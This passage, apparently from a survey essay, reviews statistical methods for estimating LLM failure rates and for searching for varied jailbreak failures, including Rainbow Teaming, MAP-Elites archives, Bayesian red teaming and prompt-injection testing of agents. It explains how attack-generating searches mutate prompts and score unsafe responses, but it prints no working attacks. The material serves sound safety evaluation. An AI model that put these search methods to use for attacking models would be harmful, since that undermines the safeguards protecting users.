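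Their alternative is stepwise uncertainty reduction. For each input the engineer could simulate next, the Gaussian process predicts the range of possible outputs. The engineer works out how uncertain α would remain after each output, averages over the outputs, and runs the input with the lowest average. Like the greedy rules for single regions, this method looks only one step ahead. Bect and colleagues also wrote down the optimal plan for a whole budget, but computing it directly becomes impractical beyond a few steps.

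Other engineers focused on the failure boundary, which separates inputs that cause a failure from those that do not. Wang, Lin and Li (2016) treated the position of this boundary as the unknown in a Bayesian experimental design. Once the boundary is known, the failure probability can be calculated from how often real conditions fall on the failing side.

These methods use a numerical output that shows how close the system came to failing, but a red team often has only a yes or no. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for yes-or-no results. It passes the Gaussian process through a logistic function, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. It also requires an operating model, which gives the probability of each input in real use and serves the same purpose as usage shares. The method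 chooses three inputs in each round.

1. Exploration picks an input where the surrogate is very uncertain, favoring inputs that are common in use.
2. Boundary refinement picks an input whose predicted failure probability is near one half, with a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. Failure sampling draws an input at random from the area where the surrogate predicts failures, again favoring common ones.

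The first two steps favor common inputs less as the rounds go on, so the search eventually reaches unusual conditions. At the end, the method runs the surrogate, which takes little compute, on a fine grid of inputs and adds up the operating probability of the inputs where the surrogate predicts failure.

Moss and colleagues tried this on three artificial problems with known answers. They fitted the same Gaussian process to 999 runs each time, varying only how the inputs were chosen. On the first problem, their method's estimate was off by 0.7% of the true value, against 26% for uniform random inputs and 58% for a regular grid. On the second, the errors were 0.7%, 17% and 26%. On the third, they were closer together, at 0.1%, 5% and 0.3%.

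The second problem also shows why the method needs all three steps. With 90 runs, the full method had an error of 3.6%, and exploration alone did nearly as well at 4.4%. Failure sampling alone produced failures in 71% of its runs, more than any other version, but its estimate was off by 22%. Boundary refinement alone was off by 94% because it doesn't search for a second group of failures after finding one.

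The main practical test used a neural network that detects runways in camera images, built for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator produced the images, and the method varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 runs and estimated the overall failure probability at 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs, with a standard error of around 40% of the estimate. The test shows that the method finds failures efficiently and converges on an estimate, but it can't show that the estimate is accurate because the detector's true failure probability is unknown.

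### What changes when the inputs are prompts

A red team can reuse much of this. It can weight inputs by how common they are, fit a surrogate that takes little compute to the results so far, and choose the probe expected to leave the least uncertainty about failure rates. Prompts cause three difficulties that runways do not.

The runway detector had only two inputs. For two-input problems, Moss and colleagues used a grid with 500 points on each side, or 250,000 in all. At the same spacing, ten inputs would need about 10²⁷ points, and an embedding may contain a thousand numbers or more. Bect and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about ten initial runs per input before adaptive selection begins. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that would be 10,000 probes. Testers avoid the grid by working from a fixed list of prompts. They can also compress the embeddings, but the surrogate then has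 less information about each prompt.

Language models also give random outputs. Bect and colleagues assumed a simulator that always returns the same output for the same input, and said that random simulators raise further problems. Moss and colleagues tested a random system, a simulated agent that must find its position from noisy readings. In a version where the agent failed about four times in 10,000 runs, their method found failures in 9% of its runs and reached a stable estimate sooner than plain sampling. For this system, they estimated the failure rate from the actual results instead of the surrogate's predictions. They averaged the results, weighting each by how common its input is in use relative to how likely the method was to choose it. The test had only one input dimension, so it provides little evidence of how the method would handle noise combined with many dimensions.

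The hardest problem is measuring the distance between prompts. An approach angle of 3 degrees is clearly closer to 3.1 than to 6, and the images change smoothly between them, but there is no agreed measure like this for prompts. A good multilingual embedding places a medical question close to its Swahili translation because they mean the same thing. If the model answers well in English and badly in Swahili, the good English results will wrongly lower the surrogate's estimate of the Swahili failure rate. A jailbreak can also turn a refusal into a failure while barely changing the topic of the request.

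### ProEval: learning from other models' mistakes

One way around the distance problem is to compare how earlier models did on each prompt, instead of comparing the prompts' wording. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. Suppose N earlier models have all answered the same list of M prompts, and yᵢ(x) is 1 if model i failed on prompt x and 0 if it did not. ProEval sets the prior mean m(x) to the share of earlier models that failed on x. Its kernel is the covariance of their results,

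k(x, x′) = Σᵢ [yᵢ(x) − m(x)][yᵢ(x′) − m(x′)]/(N − 1).

Suppose two of four earlier models failed on prompts A and B and passed C, while the other two did the opposite. Each prompt then has a prior mean of one half, A and B have a covariance of +1/3, and A and C have a covariance of −1/3. If a new model fails on A, ProEval raises its failure estimate for B and lowers the one for C, whatever the three prompts are about.

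This kernel treats a new model's failures as a blend of patterns seen in earlier models. N models supply at most N − 1 independent patterns, so a few probes can reveal a good deal about the blend. But because the blend includes only those patterns, a prompt that every earlier model handled correctly has a prior mean of 0 and no variance. ProEval calculates no expected gain from probing it, and the estimate for that prompt stays at 0 even if the team probes it and sees a failure. A red team looking for a kind of failure that is new to this model could miss it entirely.

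ProEval estimates the overall rate with Bayesian quadrature, which uses a surrogate to estimate an average over many inputs after measuring only a few. Huang and colleagues trace the approach to a 1991 paper by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan. The estimate is the average of μ(x) over all M prompts, and its variance is the average of the updated covariance over all M² pairs of prompts. The estimate represents the overall failure rate in real use only if the prompts on the list reflect that use. Otherwise the team has to weight them.

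The next probe is the one that most reduces this variance. If c(x) is the average covariance between prompt x and every prompt on the list, including itself, a probe of x reduces the variance by

c(x)²/(v(x) + σ²).

The rule favors prompts that resemble many others. If the team adds a third prompt with the same variance as the earlier two but no correlation with either, the average covariance is (0.04 + 0.032)/3 = 0.024 for each correlated prompt and 0.04/3 = 0.013 for the isolated one. Probing a correlated prompt reduces the variance of the overall rate by 0.0036, while probing the isolated one reduces it by 0.0011. The team is equally unsure about all three prompts, but probing the isolated one would not reduce its uncertainty about the other two.

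### Choosing every probe in advance

Once the team has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the fall in variance from a new probe depends on which prompts the team has already tried, not on whether the model failed on them. The team can therefore choose every probe in advance and run them all at once. This removes the difficulty of choosing batches, but the search cannot react to a surprising failure.

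This happens because the Gaussian model assumes the same noise everywhere. With a Beta distribution, the change in uncertainty depends on the result. Beta(0.6, 2.4) has the same mean and standard deviation as each prompt in the example, 20% and 20 points. Its standard deviation falls to 16 points after a non-failure but rises to 22 after a failure, because high failure rates are now more plausible. The Gaussian update gives 17.3 points in both cases. Its variance is the correct average over the two possible results, but it doesn't reflect which one the team observed.

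Huang and colleagues accept this in exchange for exact and fast formulas. They also tried a version of the surrogate made for yes-or-no results, which needs approximate calculations, and found that it often did worse. Methods that pass the surrogate through a logistic function and look for a boundary, as Moss and colleagues do, use each result to help choose the next probe. ProEval's estimation does not, though its separate procedure for finding failures does.

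### How well ProEval estimates failure rates

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on nine benchmarks and 16 models. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, when each method could use only 1% of the prompts. "Records" means that ProEval had other models' results on the same benchmark. The last two columns are for a benchmark with no earlier results, where ProEval had to use embeddings, either unmodified ("raw") or adjusted by training on other benchmarks ("tuned").

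| Benchmark | Probes | Random sampling | Records | Raw embeddings | Tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety ratings of chats) | 15 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 | 25.2 |
| DIVE (safety ratings of images) | 15 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 20 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 15 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
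| MMLU (professional law) | 15 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 16 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| ToxicChat (toxic user messages) | 15 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

With records of earlier models' results, ProEval beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. Without them, the version using raw embeddings did worse than random sampling on three benchmarks, and the version using tuned embeddings did worse on five. On DICES, both versions had more than twice the error of random sampling. A red team testing a new area of risk, where no earlier model has results, would be in this weaker position.

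Most of the gain came from the surrogate rather than the choice of probes. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, random sampling had an error of 6.7 points. ProEval's surrogate had an error of 2.7 points with randomly picked prompts and 1.5 with prompts it selected. A team could therefore get more than three quarters of the improvement by sampling at random and drawing on earlier models to interpret the results.

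The individual figures are less certain than they look. ProEval always makes the same choices, so each of its errors comes from a single run, while the figures for random sampling average five runs. On ToxicChat, the estimate using raw embeddings was off by 0.3 points with no earlier results and by 12.5 points when other models' results supplied the prior mean. More information shouldn't make an estimate that much worse, so the smaller error was probably partly luck.

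The choice of text to embed also had a large effect. Huang and colleagues compared embedding the question alone with embedding the question followed by Gemini's reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised the error on MMLU from 8.0 to 27.2 points but lowered it on DICES from 17.8 to 8.4.

ProEval's best-known claim is that it needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true rate. This result comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks, where ProEval often came that close after one or two probes. An estimate that accurate after two yes-or-no results comes almost entirely from its prior. The comparison also uses the smallest number of samples at which the error is within a point, even if the error grows again later. On three of the four benchmarks, the version with records had an error above one point after the 13 to 20 probes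 in the table, which suggests that its estimate came close to the true rate and then moved away. A team that doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the estimate is close enough to stop.

The results for other models were mixed. With records, ProEval beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks for GPT-5 and on eight of nine for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model whose mistakes differ from those of the rest, it did worse than random sampling on four of the seven benchmarks the model could be tested on. ProEval has a rule for withholding its estimate when too few earlier models resemble the new one.

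Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased and that its error is bounded, assuming that the new model and the earlier ones are all drawn from the same distribution. The bound is useful only when earlier models outnumber prompts, which might happen when a developer tests many versions of one model during training. Their experiments used 16 models and at least 700 prompts per benchmark.

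None of the nine benchmarks measures how often a model itself gives harmful answers. On the four safety benchmarks, the model acts as a judge, and a failure is a disagreement with human raters. Harmful answers from a well-trained model are usually much rarer than these disagreements, so earlier models' records would contain few failures from which to learn a kernel.

### BayesAME and the decision to stop

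*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) also uses earlier models' records but guards against relying on them too heavily. It groups prompts on which the earlier models passed and failed in exactly the same way. A Gaussian process then describes the new model's ability on each group, with a kernel that makes abilities more correlated between groups with similar records. Adding prompt embeddings brought no real improvement.

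BayesAME chooses the prompt with the largest expected information gain about the overall score. For a normal distribution, this gain is half the logarithm of the ratio between the variance before the probe and the variance after it, so the rule picks the same prompt as one that minimizes the variance after the probe. When many prompts have the same results from earlier models, BayesAME samples at random instead. The new model may behave differently on prompts within such a group, and a surrogate based only on the group can't detect this.

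With random sampling, BayesAME also calculates the estimate differently. It starts from the plain average of the results and uses the surrogate only to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. Suppose two groups each contain half the prompts, with predicted failure rates of 2% and 10%, and the sample drew 60% of its prompts from the first. The correction adds 0.1 × (10% − 2%), or 0.8 percentage points, to the average. If the sample matches the benchmark's proportions, the correction is zero, whatever the surrogate predicts.

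A team using BayesAME doesn't have to fix its budget in advance. Testing stops once the estimate has barely moved over recent probes and its 95% interval is narrower than a width the team chose. BayesAME estimates the model's actual score on the list of prompts, so its uncertainty reaches zero once the model has answered them all. ProEval averages the surrogate's predictions even for prompts it has tried, so its estimate can still be wrong after it has tried them all.

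Cordero Encinar and colleagues compared the methods on seven benchmarks in two settings. The new models were similar to the earlier ones in the first setting, while in the second they were the ten strongest available and the earlier models were much weaker. The table shows the total error over all possible sample sizes, with errors at large samples counting more. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, scored here as right or wrong. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and is scored here by the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

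| Method | GPQA, similar models | GPQA, stronger models | MMLU-Pro, similar models | MMLU-Pro, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 76.5 | 81.7 | 27.8 | 40.8 |
| BayesAME with random prompts | 66.4 | 72.7 | 17.1 | 31.1 |
| BayesAME with chosen prompts | 61.5 | 68.9 | 13.1 | 26.8 |
| ProEval | 96.3 | 418.1 | 82.6 | 570.8 |

Here too, the surrogate accounts for more of the improvement than the choice of prompts does. Choosing several prompts at once, even when planning further ahead, performed about as well as choosing one at a time.

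ProEval did poorly in tests by Cordero Encinar and colleagues, but they ran it without its rule for declining to answer and used a measure that emphasizes large samples, whereas Huang and colleagues reported results at 1% of the benchmark. Even so, a developer testing its strongest model yet is in the "stronger models" setting, where ProEval had 5 to 16 times the error of a plain random average across the benchmarks. BayesAME beat that average on every benchmark in both settings.

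BayesAME's gains were larger when answers were scored as probabilities than when they were marked right or wrong. A red team often can't get probability scores, because a harmful answer has no single correct wording whose probability the team could look up. With right-or-wrong scores, so many prompts had identical records on three of the six benchmarks that BayesAME sampled at random in both settings.

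### Using predictions without having to trust them

A posterior interval from ProEval or BayesAME is only as reliable as the surrogate behind it. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make predictions from earlier models' records, but their final interval stays valid even when those predictions are wrong. They estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed list of N questions, and the same method works for its failure rate.

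At each step, a statistical model fitted to the earlier records predicts a failure probability gᵢ for every question i. The team then draws one question at random, with a known probability qᵢ for each. If it draws question j and observes the result z, one of their two methods uses the estimate

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N + (z − gⱼ)/(Nqⱼ).

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it using the observed result. If the model fails on question i with probability pᵢ, the average value of the correction is the sum of qᵢ(pᵢ − gᵢ)/(Nqᵢ) over all questions. The qᵢ cancel, leaving the average of pᵢ minus the average of gᵢ. Adding the first term cancels the average of gᵢ, so the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are. Good predictions reduce its variance, because z − gⱼ is then usually small.

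A rule that mostly selects a few promising questions makes the estimate more erratic, because a result from one of the other questions can move it further. With 500 questions and equal chances of selection, Nqⱼ is 1, and one result can move the estimate by at most one. If a question has a tenth of that chance, its result can move the estimate ten times as far.

Hsu and Shekhar turn these estimates into a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that lets the team check the results after every probe and stop testing at any time. For each possible value of the overall rate, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, on terms that give no advantage if the value is correct. A gambler betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the team can discard every value against which the gambler has reached $20. The remaining values form the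 interval. Their other method replaces the bets with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the predictions and each possible value explain the results. Wrong predictions slow the likelihood-ratio method more, while very uneven selection probabilities hurt the betting method more.

The paper compares several rules for choosing questions on simulated data and finds that none was best everywhere. Giving every question the same chance was often competitive. One test used perfect predictions, namely the true probability of a correct answer to each question. Even then, the betting method took much longer to reach a narrow interval with a rule designed to speed it up than with equal chances. The paper is a preliminary version, but its results, like those of ProEval and BayesAME, indicate that a red team can get much of the benefit of earlier models' records while still drawing its probes at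 random.

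## The case for seeking diverse failures

The methods described so far are meant to estimate failure rates. Many red teams instead want to use their probes to find failures that differ from one another as much as possible. *RedTopic* (2025) defines practical red teaming as "the ability to uncover diverse vulnerabilities" of a model within a limited number of probes.

Supporters argue that an unknown kind of failure does more harm than an imprecise estimate of a known failure's rate. A developer that thinks its assistant gives bad medical advice 1% of the time will probably have much the same safeguards as if it knew the true figure was 1.4%. But if nobody knows that the assistant fails in Swahili, the developer will have no safeguards against that failure.

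Developers can also fix only the failures they have found. They usually do this by training the model on its own failures, paired with better responses, and a hundred variations of one failure may teach it little more than the first few. A search that rewards only success tends to produce such variations. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search guided by a single harm score can keep selecting the same family of attacks. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) warns that a high attack success rate can hide this repetition. Variety alone is easy to produce, since almost any random text is new. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods usually achieved variety or effectiveness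 but rarely both. They first had a language model list many different goals, then trained an attacker to pursue each one.

Supporters also doubt that anyone has a trustworthy prior over all possible prompts. ProEval's prior, for example, rules out failures on prompts that every earlier model handled correctly. Diversity-seeking search doesn't require a prior, though its definition of "different" also rests on assumptions.

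### How MAP-Elites works

Much of this work builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. They had engineering problems in mind, such as robot design. An ordinary search returns the fastest robot it can find, whereas MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot it can find for each combination of height and weight.

1. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few features, then divides each feature into categories or intervals. The combinations form a grid of cells, called the archive.
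2. The algorithm creates some random candidates, measures them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, only the best stays.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there. This step is called mutation.
4. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell. If the cell is empty, the copy goes in. If not, the copy replaces the occupant only if it is better.
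5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the budget runs out.

Each candidate competes only with others in its own cell, so a slow robot survives if no faster one has the same height and weight. This helps the whole search, because an altered copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did.

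A cell may stay empty because no robot can have that height and weight or because the search failed to find one, and the finished archive doesn't show which.

### Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to prompts. Its main grid crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles, making 100 cells. In each iteration, the program picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to target, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell. If the new prompt differs enough from its parent, the program sends it to the model being tested. A judge then compares the response with the one produced by the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe response.

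After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archives worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two small Meta models. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. In a version that searched for trivia questions the model would get wrong, Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the cells by reusing earlier finds, compared with 90% when the program wrote every question from scratch.

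An archive may contain far fewer kinds of failure than it has filled cells. In one test, Samvelyan and colleagues removed the rule that a new prompt must differ from its parent. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became far more alike. The categories overlap, so the search could put nearly the same prompt in many cells.

Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) keep every prompt whose response the judge rates as more than 60% likely to be unsafe. Against the model Ministral-8B, their program collected about 10,400 prompts, while their reimplementation of Rainbow Teaming collected 100. Most of that difference comes from the storage rule, since Rainbow Teaming's grid of 100 cells can't hold more than 100 prompts. Dang and colleagues measured variety of wording only for a version that kept the top-scoring prompt in each cell,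 and that version scored the same as Rainbow Teaming.

Keeping many prompts also makes the success rate depend on which ones the team counts. In one set of runs against Ministral-8B, the rate was 87% across all stored prompts, 92% counting only the middle-scoring prompt from each cell, and 96% counting only the top-scoring one.

### Mapping 625 cells

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer grid to map where models fail. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other how much authority the writer claims. Each axis has 25 intervals, which gives 625 cells. A language model places each prompt on the grid. Two judge models score the response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest score is the prompt's quality. A cell counts as a failure if any prompt in it has a quality above 0.5.

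The researchers gave MAP-Elites and several other methods, including PAIR, 15,000 queries each. PAIR uses a language model to repeatedly revise a prompt toward a fixed goal.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled by MAP-Elites | 63% | 36% | 72% |
| Failing cells found by MAP-Elites | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Cells filled by PAIR | 61% | 63% | 59% |
| Failing cells found by PAIR | 291 | 73 | 0 |

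MAP-Elites found the most failing cells on both of the models that had any failures. Random prompts filled only 5% of the grid on Llama-3-8B and less than 1% on GPT-OSS-20B, so a search that aims for empty cells reaches cells that random prompts miss.

The coverage figures are harder to interpret. Coverage here is the share of grid cells in which the search placed a prompt, whether or not the model failed. The highest coverage reported in the abstract is 63%, but the highest in the results is 72%, for GPT-5-Mini, which never failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered far more of the grid than MAP-Elites but found half as many failing cells.

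The number of failing cells depends heavily on the threshold. GPT-5-Mini's scores averaged 0.472 over its filled cells and never exceeded 0.5. Most of those scores must therefore have been close to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.4 would have counted at least 72% of the cells as failures instead of none. The number also depends on the judge. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their ten-category score with an ordinary toxicity classifier, the number of failing cells for Llama-3-8B fell from 370 to 288, though coverage hardly changed.

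Smaller searches can also vary from run to run. With 3,000 queries and three runs per model, the search found an average of 146 failing cells on Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77, and 85 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. A developer who ran the search only once on each model could not tell which result to rely on.

### ProbeLLM and grouping failures afterwards

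A team can avoid drawing a grid by finding failures first and sorting them later. ProbeLLM, the program by Huang and colleagues that returns to questions whose variants often cause errors, takes this approach. It looks for "failure modes", meaning groups of failures with a common cause. As an illustration of what the search should reward, Huang and colleagues give the formula

U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m),

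where K is the number of failure modes found, nₖ is the number of failures in mode k, and m is a cap. If m is 5, twenty failures of one kind are worth 5, while five failures of each of four kinds are worth 20. Further examples of a failure mode add nothing once the team has enough to recognize it.

The failure modes are unknown during the search, so ProbeLLM can't optimize this formula directly. Instead, it alternates between broad and local steps. In a broad step, it groups the questions tried so far by similarity, takes one example from each group, and prompts a language model to write a question on a different topic from all the examples. In a local step, it changes details of an earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, to see whether the error recurs. The model that writes the questions can run code and search the web to check the correct answer.

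After its search, ProbeLLM uses a language model to describe what was wrong with each incorrect answer. It embeds each question together with this description, then looks for dense clusters. Embedding the questions alone would group failures by topic, which could put a misread date and an arithmetic slip in the same cluster. A language model then summarizes each cluster from a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly.

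For Llama-3.1-8B, about 240 failures on existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters, while about the same number found by ProbeLLM formed 19. Few clusters contained failures from both sources. But the clustering leaves out failures that don't fit any dense group, and these made up 32% to 51% of the total, depending on the model. Some may be one-off errors, but others may be the first examples of a failure mode that the search didn't pursue.

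### Bayesian red teaming

Bayesian methods can also guide a search for failures. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) start with a large pool of candidate prompts and a classifier that scores each response between −1 and 1. A score above 0 counts as a failure. They test the model on some prompts chosen at random and fit a Gaussian process to the scores. They then choose prompts that seem likely to make the model fail in a new way.

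To do this, they subtract a penalty for repetition from the score f(u) of each prompt u:

L(u) = f(u) − λg(u).

Here g(u) measures how much the wording of the collected failures would overlap if u joined them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The program adjusts λ as it runs to keep the collection varied. It selects the next probe with the largest expected improvement, the average of max(L(u) − c, 0), where c is the best penalized score so far. When calculating c, Lee and colleagues count every score above 0 as 0, so that one extremely offensive response doesn't raise the threshold for later prompts.

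If the surrogate predicts L(u) with mean μ and standard deviation s, and z = (μ − c)/s, the expected improvement is

(μ − c)Φ(z) + sφ(z),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The first term favors prompts with high predicted scores, and the second favors uncertain ones.

Suppose c is 0 and there is no penalty yet. The surrogate predicts a score of 0.2 for prompt A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.3 for prompt B, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected improvement is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, so the search chooses A, which the surrogate already predicts will almost certainly fail. A team that wanted to learn the two scores would choose B. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected information gain about the measured prompt's score is 0.35 nats for A and 1.42 for B.

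The penalty can change which probe the search picks. If A closely resembles earlier failures, the penalty might lower its mean by 0.25 and B's by only 0.05. Expected improvement then falls to 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B, so the search now picks B. It does so because B is less repetitive, and anything the team learns about failure rates is incidental. A team could use the same Gaussian process to find failures or to estimate their rates, but each goal needs a different rule for choosing probes.

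Lee and colleagues tested this on BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, with a pool of a million machine-written messages and a limit of 20,000 probes. Randomly chosen messages produced failures 0.8% of the time, or about 160 in all. Bayesian red teaming raised this to 10.3%, or about 2,060, and a version that could also replace words in the messages reached 39%. Both Bayesian versions found slightly more varied failures than random choice did. This is a large gain for a team that wants examples, but only the random rate estimates how often the chatbot fails on messages from the pool. The other two rates are about 13 and 49 times as high.

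Huang and colleagues, who built ProEval, describe Bayesian red teaming as an optimization method that relies on a heuristic penalty to force variety, and they call Rainbow Teaming highly inefficient in its use of probes. Their own search for failures aims to find every input whose predicted failure score exceeds a threshold.

### Measures of diversity

The penalty in Bayesian red teaming uses Self-BLEU, the most common measure of diversity in this field. BLEU, originally a metric for grading translations, measures how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each prompt in a collection with all the others and averages the scores. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) follows earlier work in reporting 1 minus Self-BLEU as its main diversity score, and also reports distances between embeddings.

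These scores measure differences in wording or meaning, which may not match differences in the model's failures. A hundred rewordings of a prompt that exposes one failure will look diverse. Two prompts that differ only in the name of a drug will look nearly identical, even if they expose separate gaps in the model's medical knowledge. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that varied embeddings don't guarantee varied attack styles or kinds of risk.

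Other teams sort failures into categories and measure how evenly they are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests agents for prompt injection, classifies each confirmed failure by its consequence, the method of injection and the place where the instruction was hidden. If pₖ is the share of failures in category k, two standard measures are

Shannon entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²).

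The entropy here measures how evenly known failures are spread across categories, whereas in the Bayesian methods it measured uncertainty about a failure rate.

Entropy and the Gini–Simpson index can disagree with coverage. Suppose there are ten categories and two programs each find 100 failures. The first finds 91 in one category and one in each of the other nine. The second finds 50 in each of two categories. The first program has better coverage, but the second scores higher on both entropy (0.69 against 0.50) and the Gini–Simpson index (0.50 against 0.17). A team worried about unknown kinds of failure should prefer the first program.

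### What filled and empty cells leave unknown

A filled cell can show that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 iterations allow about 20 candidates for each of its 100 cells. Even if the mutator wrote those 20 prompts independently, a cell where the model fails on 10% of prompts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one failure. On the finished map, that cell would usually look the same as one where the model always fails.

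Supporters reply that frequency matters less when a failure is severe or when an attacker is looking for it. Someone who has found a working prompt will use it again, even if ordinary users would rarely write it. This is a good reason to search for rare failures, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of 370 failing cells to repair first.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee that the remaining cells are free of severe failures. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, studied models that grade steps of reasoning, but their argument applies to any grid. They distinguish the share of cells that a search has visited from the share in which it has found a failure. They prove that, however much of the grid a team has repaired, the worst failure may be in a cell it hasn't repaired. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, the worst remaining failure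 had a severity of 0.95 out of 1 when the search had covered 55% of the cells, still 0.95 at 82%, and 0.62 at 96%.

A stronger guarantee requires a measure of distance between attacks. If every possible attack is within distance r of one the team has checked, no checked attack has severity above ε, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack can have severity above ε + Lr. Shihab and Afrin stress that the distance has to reflect the full content of an attack, not just its cell, and nobody has such a distance for prompts in general.

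Coverage depends on how the grid is designed. The 33 cells that random prompts filled on Llama-3-8B are 5% of a 25-by-25 grid, but the same prompts could fill every cell of a 5-by-5 grid. The grid used by Munshi and colleagues has no axis for language, so a Swahili prompt shares a cell with an English prompt of the same style, and only the one with the higher score is kept. Both the Rainbow Teaming and the RainbowPlus papers list hand-picked features as a limitation. ProbeLLM and *Incremental Speciation* avoid the grid by grouping texts by similarity. But this has the same problem as using Gaussian processes on prompts, because a similarity measure that ignores language will also miss the Swahili failures.

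The mutator can affect the results as much as the tested model does. In the original experiments, Rainbow Teaming used a 70-billion-parameter mutator and reached a success rate of about 92% against Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Dang and colleagues ran a version with a 3-billion-parameter mutator for comparison, and it reached between 36% and 47% against Llama 3.1, a slightly later model of the same size. The judges and starting prompts also differed, so the mutator may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer with a weak mutator could conclude that the model is safe in a cell that is empty only because the mutator failed to find an attack.

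Finally, diversity scores reward differences even if users never encounter them. On a map of the invented assistant with one cell per region, Swahili would count as much as everyday English, which is used 90 times as much. Supporters see this as an advantage, because a search weighted by usage share might never reach Swahili. But a grid also gives equal weight to combinations that no user would write, and testing those leaves fewer probes for Swahili.

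### Repairing failures and measuring them later

Supporters can point to evidence that the failures these searches find help repair models. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the attack prompts that Rainbow Teaming had found for it. The success rate of 300 other prompts from the same kind of search fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's general abilities. But when they ran the whole search again on the repaired model, the new prompts succeeded 39% of the time, so the 300 earlier prompts had made the repair look far more complete than it was.

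It is less clear whether variety made the training work. Shihab and Afrin also repaired a model by training it on failures from an archive, but they attribute the improvement to training on attacks at all, not to the archive's diversity. In the ProbeLLM experiments, training helped most when it used 150 to 200 failures and slightly less when it used more. Huang and colleagues suggest, but didn't establish, that the extra failures were redundant, which would favor variety.

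A map of failures can also help a team measure rates, because it suggests where to draw the boundaries between regions. Crossing fifty languages with forty topics left five of 10,000 probes for each region. If the team makes one region for each of the 19 failure modes that ProbeLLM found in Llama-3.1-8B, plus one for everything else, each region gets 500 probes. Five clean results in a region leave a 5% chance that its failure rate is above 39%, while 500 clean results lower that threshold to 0.6%.

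The team needs new probes for this, because the search chose the archived ones for making the model fail. It also has to define each region so that it includes prompts the model handles well. A cell in Rainbow Teaming's grid already does, because anyone can sort a prompt by risk and style before the model answers. ProbeLLM's clusters depend partly on a description of the error, so nobody can tell whether a new prompt belongs to one until the model has failed on it. The team would have to rewrite each cluster as a rule about prompts alone, and could start with the similar questions that the model answered correctly. The region that covers all remaining prompts needs a substantial share of the probes, because any kind of failure that the search missed will be there.

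## The case for random sampling with known probabilities

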